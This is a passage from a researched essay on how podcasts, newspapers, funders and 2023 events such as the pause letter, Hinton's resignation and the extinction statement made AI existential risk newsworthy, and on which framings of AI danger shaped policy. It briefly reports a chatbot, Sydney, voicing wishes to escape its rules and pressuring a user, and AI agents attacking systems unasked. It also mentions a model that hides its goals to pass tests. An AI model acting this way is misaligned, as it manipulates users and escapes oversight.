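New books often determined when guests were interviewed. In September 2018, according to the episode list *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, Harris talked to Harari about a new book. In April 2019 he devoted an episode to *Possible Minds*, an anthology of 25 essays on AI, and interviewed three of its contributors. He spoke to Eric Schmidt in April 2022, five months after *The Age of AI* came out. 80,000 Hours had already done a popular episode on one of Brian Christian's earlier books, so its staff read *The Alignment Problem* when it came out and had him back.

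Authors with a book to sell have a reason to accept interviews, and usually a publicist to suggest them. Researchers who publish at computer science conferences have neither, which favoured Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell over Gebru. This does not fully explain who was invited, because O'Neil and Crawford had also written successful books.

Guests may also have led hosts to other guests. Of the ten people in Harris's column, eight had also appeared on Fridman's show by July 2023, as had Harris. Guests recommending one another could explain the overlap, but so could hosts listening to each other's shows. 80,000 Hours publishes an email address for suggestions. Klein got onto its podcast in 2021 by writing to Robert Wiblin, because he had been thinking about how effective altruism should influence the press.

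Fame was another factor in who was invited. Musk had been on Fridman's show three times by the end of 2021. Klein told 80,000 Hours that few subjects guarantee an audience, but that it is "very easy to get traffic for writing about Elon Musk".

### Klein on how journalists choose their subjects

Klein is a useful witness because he had run newsrooms and had readers in government. He had co-founded Vox and had recently left it when Wiblin interviewed him. Wiblin said that 40 percent of the incoming Biden administration followed Klein on Twitter.

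Klein told 80,000 Hours that journalists have no rigorous method for deciding what matters. They guess how important a subject is and how much it will interest readers, and they see on social media what everyone else is discussing. They also keep covering whatever they covered before, which Klein called path dependence. American tax policy, for example, has committees in Congress, think tanks, lobbyists and reporters who know them all, so even a small change to a tax rate gets plenty of attention. Klein thought AI would matter more over the next 10 or 15 years, but in early 2021 no congressional committee dealt mainly with AI, and it was not really anyone's particular job in the executive branch.

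He made an exception for existential risk. He said it was "like catnip for readers" because it sounded like the news stories that would precede the events of the *Terminator* films. He thought it got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next twenty years. Editors could sell readers a story about killer computers, but they had few reporters who could cover AI every week, and newspapers short of money are reluctant to try new beats.

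Klein's view that existential risk got too much coverage does not fit easily with the content analyses, which found little such coverage. He may have been thinking of what people read and shared, which those studies did not measure. He was probably right about readers' tastes. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* wrote two articles in 2023 on the best and worst that AI might bring, and said the worst cases had attracted five times as many readers.

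Klein also warned campaigners that publicity could backfire. In his experience, a subject polarises as soon as it becomes part of the fight between the American parties, and then Congress can't pass anything on it. He pointed out that Congress had overhauled a controversial education law in 2015 with very little public argument. Getting AI risk onto the front page might therefore make it seem more important but also make it harder to legislate on.

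He did not think telling reporters they were doing it wrong would fix the coverage. He wanted donors to pay for small teams inside established newsrooms, each with its own editor and writers. If a team succeeded, the newsroom might fund it from ordinary revenue, and competitors might copy it.

### The money

Klein had already tried this at Vox with Future Perfect, which began in 2018 and covers subjects that effective altruists consider important, including existential risk, global poverty and factory farming. He worked with the Rockefeller Foundation on the project's first funding, but did not say how much the foundation gave. Other donors joined later, and Vox's advertising covered some of the cost. Future Perfect's contributors included Ron Klain, who wrote about pandemic preparedness years before he became Biden's chief of staff.

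In August 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project planned for 2023. When FTX collapsed in November, Vox disclosed the grant in its coverage and paused the project. The same month, Future Perfect's Kelsey Piper published messages in which Bankman-Fried dismissed much of his public talk about ethics. This shows some independence, although Vox had little to gain by protecting him after he lost his fortune.

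Klein told 80,000 Hours that journalism keeps its funding separate from its content. If a donor paid for a reporter on AI and the reporter decided that the risk was overstated, the donor would have to accept it. But donors can respect that separation and still influence the news by funding full-time reporters on the subjects they choose. Media researchers call this agenda-setting, and Klein was open about wanting it.

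The *80,000 Hours Podcast* had much closer ties to its main source of money. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 80,000 Hours about $1.1 million in 2017 and about $4.8 million in 2019. These grants supported the whole organisation, including its career advice, so only part of the money went to the podcast. Open Philanthropy also supported the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and has paid stipends of up to $50,000 for a year. Its fellows work in established newsrooms, including *Time*, whose own editors decide what to publish. The first fellows started too late to have influenced coverage before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's money also paid for some fellows in Congress.

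Subscribers funded Harris's podcast and sponsors funded Fridman's, so neither needed money from foundations. In the summer of 2023, Fridman's sponsors included companies selling mattresses, vitamin drinks, macadamia nuts and online therapy. Another sponsor, the investment firm Numerai, had an interest in AI, and its founder had once been a guest, but there is no sign that the firm wanted listeners to worry about extinction.

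In surveys of effective altruists, at least four times as many people had first heard of the movement from Harris's podcast as from Future Perfect. The comparison is crude because Harris probably has the larger audience, but it suggests that foundation money wasn't necessary for the ideas to spread.

### Complaints about who was heard

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, argues that reporters quoted warnings about AI without explaining where they came from. Her Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, traces them to effective altruism and rationalism, an overlapping movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. She names Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the two movements' biggest funders, and says the press rarely mentioned them. She points out that the Future of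 Life Institute, which many articles treated as a small charity, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work.

Those are sensible questions, and a reader would want to know about the half-billion dollars. Weiss-Blatt bases her claim about missing context on her own reading and on interviews with reporters. She does not count the articles that left it out, so it is hard to say how common the problem was. She also criticizes one side much more harshly, saying that AI's optimists "build" while its pessimists try to stop them. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and readers of his optimistic essays would want to know that too.

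Some of her evidence suggests that AI executives did not depend on the press for their views of AI risk. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claiming that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His examples are people who posted on the forum, read Bostrom's book or spoke at the movement's conferences. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. Habryka has an obvious interest in making LessWrong sound important. If he is even partly right, though, these executives encountered the argument about existential risk directly, without needing a newspaper or podcast.

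Gebru and other researchers who study AI's present harms complain instead that, until famous men began warning about AI, the press ignored people who had been doing so for years. In August 2023 *Rolling Stone* profiled Gebru, Buolamwini and several others under the headline "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI". That December *The New York Times* published a guide to the people behind modern AI that named only men, including Yudkowsky.

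The complaint that bias researchers were left out applies more to podcasts than to newspapers. Reporters had already covered both Buolamwini and Gebru, but almost none of the people who had done the best-known work on bias appeared on the long interview shows. An adviser who kept up with AI mainly through Harris and Fridman could have understood the paperclip argument well without ever hearing a researcher explain how face-recognition software fails.

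Defenders of the coverage reply that donors did not control what editors published and that outlets such as Vox disclosed their grants. They also point to scientists who reached the same view without the movement's money. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, about half a century before either movement existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, made his career at the University of Toronto and Google before he began warning about existential risk in 2023. These examples show that people other than paid campaigners also believed in the danger. Weiss-Blatt's point about disclosure still holds, because reporters mostly quoted other people.

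## How did human extinction reach the front pages in spring 2023?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, newspapers seldom mentioned the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Exactly six months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", and newspapers around the world reported it. The argument had hardly changed since Bostrom's book, but reporters now had a product their readers could try, appeals signed by well-known scientists, and a one-sentence statement they could print in full.

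### A chatbot that anyone could try

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. At first, reporters wrote about what those users were doing with it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which criticizes the alarm that followed, describes early articles about copyright in AI-generated images, students cheating on essays, and New York City's decision to block ChatGPT in its schools.

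In February Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist and co-host of *Hard Fork*, published a story about a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot was built on OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft was letting a limited group test it. Roose talked to it for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, answered that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. It listed destructive things it might do, such as hacking into computers and spreading lies. Then it told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. The *Times* put the story on its front page and the whole transcript online.

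Roose's conversation with Sydney was weak evidence about superintelligence. He had steered the chatbot towards strange subjects, and its answers, like LaMDA's the year before, could easily have come from the science fiction in its training data. Unlike Blake Lemoine, who had believed that LaMDA was a person, Roose said that Sydney was not sentient, but he still found the conversation disturbing. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions. The company had evidently released a product without knowing how it would behave. That was a small, real example of the alignment problem, although Sydney did nothing to stop Microsoft from changing it.

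Some newspapers were already printing arguments about extinction. On 18 February *Göteborgs-Posten*, a Swedish daily, ran an opinion piece that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, because systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from general AI. Six days later, it published another whose title complained that scaremongering about AI hid the real problems. (One of its authors, Moa Johansson, later helped to write the study by Bruinsma and colleagues that records both articles.)

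Ezra Klein brought the subject to a much larger audience with his *New York Times* column of 12 March. In 2021 he had thought that existential risk got too much coverage. Now he wrote that the people building AI expected enormous changes within a few years, that they did not understand their own systems, and that society would have to adapt faster or slow the technology down. He cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and would die out or permanently lose power as a result. He asked whether readers would work on a technology they thought had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity, though he did not predict extinction himself.

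The number soon sounded firmer than it was. On 24 March the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the same newspaper that half of more than 700 researchers had put the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10 percent or more. Only about 160 of the roughly 700 participants had answered that question, and most of the researchers invited to take the survey had not replied. Reporters could now write that AI experts saw a serious chance of catastrophe, which was more useful to them than another warning from Elon Musk.

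### The pause letter and the *Time* essay

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute's open letter was dated 22 March, but most newspapers reported it about a week later. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people had signed by the time newspapers reported it, including Musk, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

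The 2015 letter had asked for research, which hardly anyone opposed. The 2023 letter made a demand that companies could accept or refuse within days, so reporters could ask everyone in the industry which side they were on. It also mentioned propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". People could sign because they were worried about any of these dangers, and newspapers could emphasize whichever one suited their readers.

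Some of the letter's first signatures were false, and the institute had to start checking names. The letter cited a paper on language models by Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, who objected that the letter neglected present harms. Their criticism probably brought the letter more publicity, since a dispute between experts gave newspapers a second story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He had made his case on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* in February, but his essay in *Time* on 29 March reached people outside its audience. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and thought states should be willing to bomb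 a data centre that broke the ban.

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News read Yudkowsky's six words aloud at the White House press briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, then said that the government was working on a coordinated approach to AI's risks and opportunities.

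The link between the *Time* essay and Doocy's question is unusually clear, because he used Yudkowsky's exact words and named his institute one day after the essay appeared. Nobody would have asked the president's spokeswoman that question a month earlier. This is a literal case of agenda-setting, but it shows only that one journalist had read another publication. The spokeswoman's answer described existing policy in general terms, and the laughter suggests that few people in the room took the warning seriously.

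### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

In April Ian Hogarth, an investor, warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

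Hinton was harder to dismiss than anyone who had spoken before him, because he had no rival company, unlike Musk, and had helped to invent the technology, unlike Bostrom or Yudkowsky. His resignation gave reporters a personal story. Headlines made it sound like a protest against Google, but Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that the company had acted very responsibly and that he had left so he could speak freely. Much of the interview was about fake images, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, but the reports that followed often led with the threat to humanity. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the British press, names him as that year's new player.

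On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* also lists the California congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid.

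The pause letter had lost potential supporters by proposing a particular remedy. The new statement proposed none, so people who disagreed about pauses, licences or research could all sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Roose had had his conversation with the chatbot Sydney fifteen weeks earlier. But the statement gave officials who agreed with it no guidance on what to do next, and company heads could sign it without promising to change anything.

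In February, *Time*'s cover story on AI was about an arms race between technology companies. Its cover for 12 June read "The End of Humanity". By mid-June the idea was familiar enough to joke about. Nerlich describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub says that AI could kill humans within two years, but that on the plus side they can stop worrying about climate change.

### How a fringe claim became reportable

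In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and another physicist, Frank Wilczek, wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". They were as distinguished as most of the people who signed in 2023, and the line was easy to quote, but newspapers went back to writing about products. The most obvious difference in 2023 was that readers had used ChatGPT, or knew someone who had, so reporters no longer had to persuade them that machines could do surprising things.

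ChatGPT's release alone does not explain why newspapers turned to extinction, because they spent December and January covering homework and copyright. The coverage changed after respected figures publicly warned of extinction. Reporters could quote Hinton's view that AI may kill everyone without having to defend it themselves. In June, the *Columbia Journalism Review* made a similar point, writing that experts might not agree that AI threatened humanity's existence, but their debate seemed to oblige journalists to cover it.

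The best evidence of how this worked in practice is *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. Horváthová searched British newspapers for the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 196 relevant articles, with a peak in May. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. In the five she read closely, journalists tended to present the danger by quoting somebody influential, explain little about how it might come about, and move on to another subject. Five articles are a small basis for a general claim, and Horváthová says she opposes the focus on distant apocalypse. But her observation fits the events, because the extinction statement contained no argument that a short news report could repeat.

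Her examples also show how each event became background for the next. A long *Daily Mail* article that asked whether AI could destroy humanity relied on Musk, Wozniak and the pause letter, and explained the paperclip machine. Two Oxford professors who wrote in *The Times* that humans were still in control mentioned Hinton's resignation and a White House meeting. In *The Guardian*, the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of the apocalypse silly and said it served as advertising for technology companies, and he too discussed the pause letter. Opponents had to repeat the claim to attack it, which kept it in the news.

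Marche's suspicion has some merit, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and Altman gave up little by signing. But it doesn't explain well why Hinton, who left his job, or Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut the industry down, warned of extinction. Editors had their own commercial reason to print the warnings, since readers liked frightening stories about AI.

### What the counts show

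Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, all from popular free news sites. Two readers checked 200 sentences about danger from each period, and the ranges in the table show their separate results.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with some language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
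| Checked sentences in which AI was the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Checked sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Sentences in which AI thinks, knows or speaks | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The number of articles changed far more than the proportion about danger. The study's abstract gives a tenfold rise, but its monthly averages show a rise of a little over sixfold. Among passages about danger, the share in which AI was the threat rose from about a third to about two thirds. Forms of the word "warn" became up to three times as common. Quotations and leaders' titles also became more common, though to a lesser degree. This is what one would expect if signatories and company heads were driving the news, but some of the quotations came from chatbots.

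Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the shift to practical dangers such as AI-assisted fraud and cheating in exams. The rest came from broad or unspecified threats, a category that would include extinction among many other things. They do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their sample excludes *The New York Times* because of its paywall, so it misses the original stories about Sydney and Hinton.

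Headlines were gloomier than articles. Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 by theme in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*. "Impending danger" was the largest group at 37 percent, followed by plain explanation at 26 percent and useful applications at 13 percent. The number of headlines per month rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Newspapers of the left and right described the danger similarly.

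The 37 percent of headlines classed as warning of impending danger were not all about extinction. They include a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one from *The Independent* reporting that Musk planned a rival chatbot after warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins did not count the two kinds separately, and they stopped collecting headlines on the day the extinction statement came out.

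Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure what they call AI anxiety. They took 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, covering the same twelve months that Ryazanov and colleagues studied. They gave each headline a single score based on nine features, including whether AI was the one doing something, whether the verb normally describes a human action, whether the headline mentioned a frightening outcome, and whether it used clickbait devices such as questions. A headline with a high score therefore makes AI sound like an independent and mysterious being, but only sometimes mentions extinction.

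The average anxiety score rose by 10.6 percent after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 6.8 percent in the five national newspapers but rose by 61.4 percent in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms new to the subject lacked the expertise to cover it calmly. For example, *Münchner Merkur* and *Manchester Evening News* had published almost nothing on AI before, and coverage in both became more anxious.

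The regional figure probably exaggerates the change. *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten papers, published roughly three quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT but only about a third afterwards, so the average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style. Headlines in four of the five regional papers did become more anxious, by between 16 and 59 percent. The national papers matter more for a study of elites because officials are more likely to read them. Their headlines became slightly less anxious on this measure, while the number of headlines grew more than fivefold.

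Press coverage of language models from 2018 to 2023 was mostly neutral to positive in tone, so it would be misleading to describe the whole period as a panic. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 24,827 English-language articles published between January 2018 and November 2023. The tone was most favourable in articles about business and more reserved in those about regulation and security. Press releases explain some of the positive tone, because two distributors, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied more than 3,000 of the articles.

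João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They treated its arrival as unavoidable and its outcome as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over it, rather than simply promoting AI or predicting doom. Magalhães thinks this helped the technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse AI altogether. Readers who adopted this view would have been more inclined to ask how to manage AI than whether to build it.

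### A small share of a much larger total

Allaham and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much AI coverage concerned existential risk. They used an AI model to analyze 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and identified descriptions of harm in 16,312. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent of those, compared with 50.6 percent for harms to society such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent for legal harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Just under 3 percent of all the articles therefore described existential risk.

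Among articles about harm, existential risk's share was 9.1 percent in right-leaning outlets, 6.8 percent in left-leaning ones and 9 percent in Europe. These are averages over almost three years, so the share in May 2023 was probably higher. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had found. Even if the true shares were two or three times as high, existential risk would still be a minor part of the coverage.

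Horváthová's count is consistent with this. She found 196 articles in 33 newspapers over six months, or about one a day for the entire British press, and she included stories about autonomous weapons. Nerlich did a narrower search of a news database on 8 June, for articles on AI that used the phrase "existential risk", and found about 200 from British newspapers, going back to 2007.

Many people who followed the news that spring would have guessed a figure much higher than 7.2 percent. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication professor at Northwestern University who later helped produce that figure, complained to Freethink about "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". His complaint and the figure are compatible if people mostly remembered a few stories, such as the *Time* cover. The percentage also doesn't reflect the growth in the volume of coverage. Even if existential risk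 had kept a constant share of the coverage on the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, readers would have seen six times as many articles about it.

How quickly interest fell back is less clear, because most of the detailed studies stop at the end of May 2023, when the number of articles was still rising, and nobody appears to have published a monthly count of extinction stories for the rest of the year. Sanguinetti and Palomo's anxiety score began to fall in March in both regional and national papers, although the number of headlines kept growing and by May had reached ten times its November level. Xian and colleagues found that coverage jumped with product launches and policy debates, which suggests that talk of extinction also came in bursts and faded between them.

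Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Bárbara Mota's analysis of 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers in the global North and South (Freie Universität Berlin, 2026). Disinformation, elections and regulation drove the increase.

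## Which ways of describing the danger spread, and which faded?

Governments took up some descriptions of AI's dangers within a few years and ignored others that were just as well known. By the end of 2023, the race with China and the problem of biased algorithms had both shaped laws or regulations, and leaders were comparing AI to nuclear weapons in speeches. The thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at any human cost stayed in books and podcasts. No government adopted the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023.

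### Killer robots and paperclips

The killer robot is the oldest of these ideas. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and ended with robots killing all but one human. Hollywood spread the image, and from 2013 campaigners used the phrase for weapons that choose their own targets. Its use in American coverage of AI peaked in 2015.

Officials adopted the image of the killer robot only to describe weapons. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under an existing treaty on inhumane weapons, and the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on them in December 2023. The image hindered people who were worried about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films about killer robots leave audiences thinking an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains, not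 in serious policy debates.

Bostrom published the paperclip example in a 2003 essay, and authors and podcast hosts spread it. It probably reached its widest audience through *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017. The player first clicks a button to make one paperclip and eventually uses up the universe making more.

Of the seven framings compared here, this one comes closest to the alignment argument itself. But an official who understood it would still not know what to do, because the story doesn't include a company to inspect or a product to recall. It also sounds silly, and the underlying idea reached governments in drier language. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mentions problems of control and "alignment with human intent".

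### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and the race with China

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The comparison was most prominent in the extinction statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a similar agency in May.

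Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws on a fear that people already have. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear war in 1983, viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe. Pandemics were even fresher in memory in 2023, since most governments had just been through one. But no government set up the inspectorate, partly because software is hard to check, as Kissinger had pointed out.

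The race with China became prominent after July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee took up the theme in a book the next year. In 2021 an official American commission led by Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was not ready to compete. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

The race framing presents the danger as a rival building powerful AI first, which gives officials a reason to speed up. It was still in use in late 2026, when the US government announced on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country was in a race and added, "We intend to win it."

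### Biased algorithms and stochastic parrots

Reporters and academics made biased algorithms a public issue after ProPublica's 2016 investigation, and legislators followed within five years. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias. The European Commission's draft AI Act of the same year listed hiring, credit scoring and policing among its high-risk uses.

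These cases had identifiable victims, and discrimination was already illegal. Interest in bias seems to have continued after ChatGPT's release, since legal harms such as discrimination were far more common than existential risk in the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from the paper that Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw in 2020. She published it in March 2021 with the linguist Emily Bender and other co-authors. They argued that a language model strings words together based on how often they appear together in its training text, without reference to meaning. Sam Altman joked about the phrase on Twitter soon after ChatGPT came out, and the American Dialect Society named it the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

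Officials hardly used the phrase "stochastic parrot." "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended documenting training data and considering energy costs, but nobody could guess that from the phrase, which describes a language model without naming any harm it does. If anything, the phrase gave officials a reason to think language models were less important than they looked.

The parrot comparison also became harder to defend as the technology improved. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The comparison implies that AI only repeats text, which doesn't account for agents carrying out an attack.

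In July 2023 Ezra Klein told 80,000 Hours that people worried about bias and people worried about superintelligence were "arguing about what kind of thing we are facing", not simply about different harms from the same thing. The parrot and the paperclip machine illustrate this disagreement, since the parrot understands nothing, while the paperclip machine may understand people very well but not care what they want.

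### The call to pause

The pause letter proposed the clearest remedy, and biologists had done something similar in 1974, when they voluntarily stopped some genetic engineering experiments. But no government agency had the authority to stop a company from training a model, or a reliable way to know that training was happening.

Something like a pause did happen in Italy. On 31 March 2023, within days of the letter appearing, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check and gave users more information and control over their data. The regulator based its order on privacy law, not on any risk of extinction, and set conditions that a company could meet.

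### Why some travelled better

The table compares the seven framings. The entries are rough judgements, and the last column stops at the end of 2023.

| Framing | Familiar comparison? | Remedy | Existing institution | Official use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer robot | Yes, from films | A ban on some weapons | UN arms talks | For weapons only |
| Paperclip maximiser | No | More research | None | No |
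| Nuclear weapons and pandemics | Yes | Inspections and treaties | A model to copy, but no agency for AI | Mostly in speeches |
| Race with China | Yes, the Cold War | Spending and export controls | Defence and commerce departments | Yes |
| Biased algorithms | Yes, discrimination | Audits, bans and appeals | Courts and regulators | Yes |
| Stochastic parrot | Partly | Unclear | None | No |
| Pause | Partly | Stop training large models | None with the power | No |

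The two framings that went furthest both gave an existing institution a task it already knew how to do. The Commerce Department had been restricting exports for decades, and courts had long experience with discrimination. Familiarity does not explain much, since everyone knew about killer robots, yet the image did little for the argument about losing control. A clear remedy was not enough either, because the call for a pause had one and did not get as far.

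Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and these framings differed in other ways. Defence companies and chipmakers stood to gain from a race with China, while nobody made money from paperclip stories. Bias had already harmed people, so officials did not have to trust someone else's claim that it was a danger.

### Why governments preferred "frontier AI"

In 2023, officials who had come to worry about advanced AI usually talked about "frontier AI" and "safety testing". A minister could warn about "frontier AI" by saying only that nobody fully understood the newest and most capable models, whereas a minister who warned about superintelligence would have had to explain when it was coming and why it would disobey.

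Lawyers could also define it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied its main reporting rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no model was known to have crossed at the time. A rule like that affects a few rich companies and exempts thousands of small ones. Nobody could write a similar rule for superintelligence, because there was no example to measure.

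Testing was familiar from cars, aircraft and medicines. An official could support it without deciding whether Bostrom was right, because testers could use the same tests to check whether a model could help someone make bioweapons, which worried security agencies, and whether it showed signs that it might escape control.

But testing did not resolve Bostrom's worry about a treacherous turn, because a machine hiding its goals might pass every test. The new vocabulary also suited the companies. Four of them, including OpenAI and Google, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. "Frontier" sounds adventurous, and it directs attention to the next model instead of the software that courts and employers already use.

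The American government eventually adopted the word "superintelligence", but not the warning that came with it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, at least until his science adviser drafts another. In federal documents, it can therefore apply even to a program that sorts letters. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had also polled his followers on social media, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

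### Klein's advice to campaigners

In the same July 2023 interview, Klein discussed how to turn worry about AI into law. He did not think "We're going to slow you down" was a winning political position, but he thought "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" could be. Both might delay a model equally, but the second gives a reason that voters already accept for other products. He pointed out that nobody in America is allowed to build a nuclear power plant as fast as possible by cutting corners.

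Klein's main example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a model reaches its answers. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had included explainability in his plan for AI legislation, although people had told him it might be impossible. Klein thought campaigners could win a strict explainability requirement, which would have kept every major model off the market because no company knew how to comply.

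He also suggested making developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A microwave maker is responsible if a badly made microwave explodes, but not if someone hits another person with one. Under such a rule, a company would want to be able to show a court that it had tested its model thoroughly. Klein was less confident about outside audits. He had talked to some auditors and doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them, so he worried about "audit-washing", in which a meaningless check makes a product look safe.

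Klein expected Congress to act only after something went wrong, such as a death, a huge scam or a failure of critical infrastructure. He said attention had already fallen over the previous couple of months because there had been no major release since GPT-4. He advised campaigners to publish detailed proposals in the meantime and get to know the people who would need them, since a report with few readers can matter a great deal if most of them work for Congress.

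Klein was right that a general pause would not become law. The other half of his prediction was less accurate. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, fits it best, because providers of high-risk systems must show that they meet certain standards before selling them. But the European Commission had proposed the act two years before Klein spoke. Biden's executive order required companies to report their safety test results but did not set a pass mark, so a company with alarming results could still have released its model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

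California is a closer test because legislators there tried both approaches. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So the demand that succeeded in America was usually weaker than Klein's. Companies had to disclose what they were doing, but they didn't have to meet a standard first.

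### Would nearer harms have persuaded more people?

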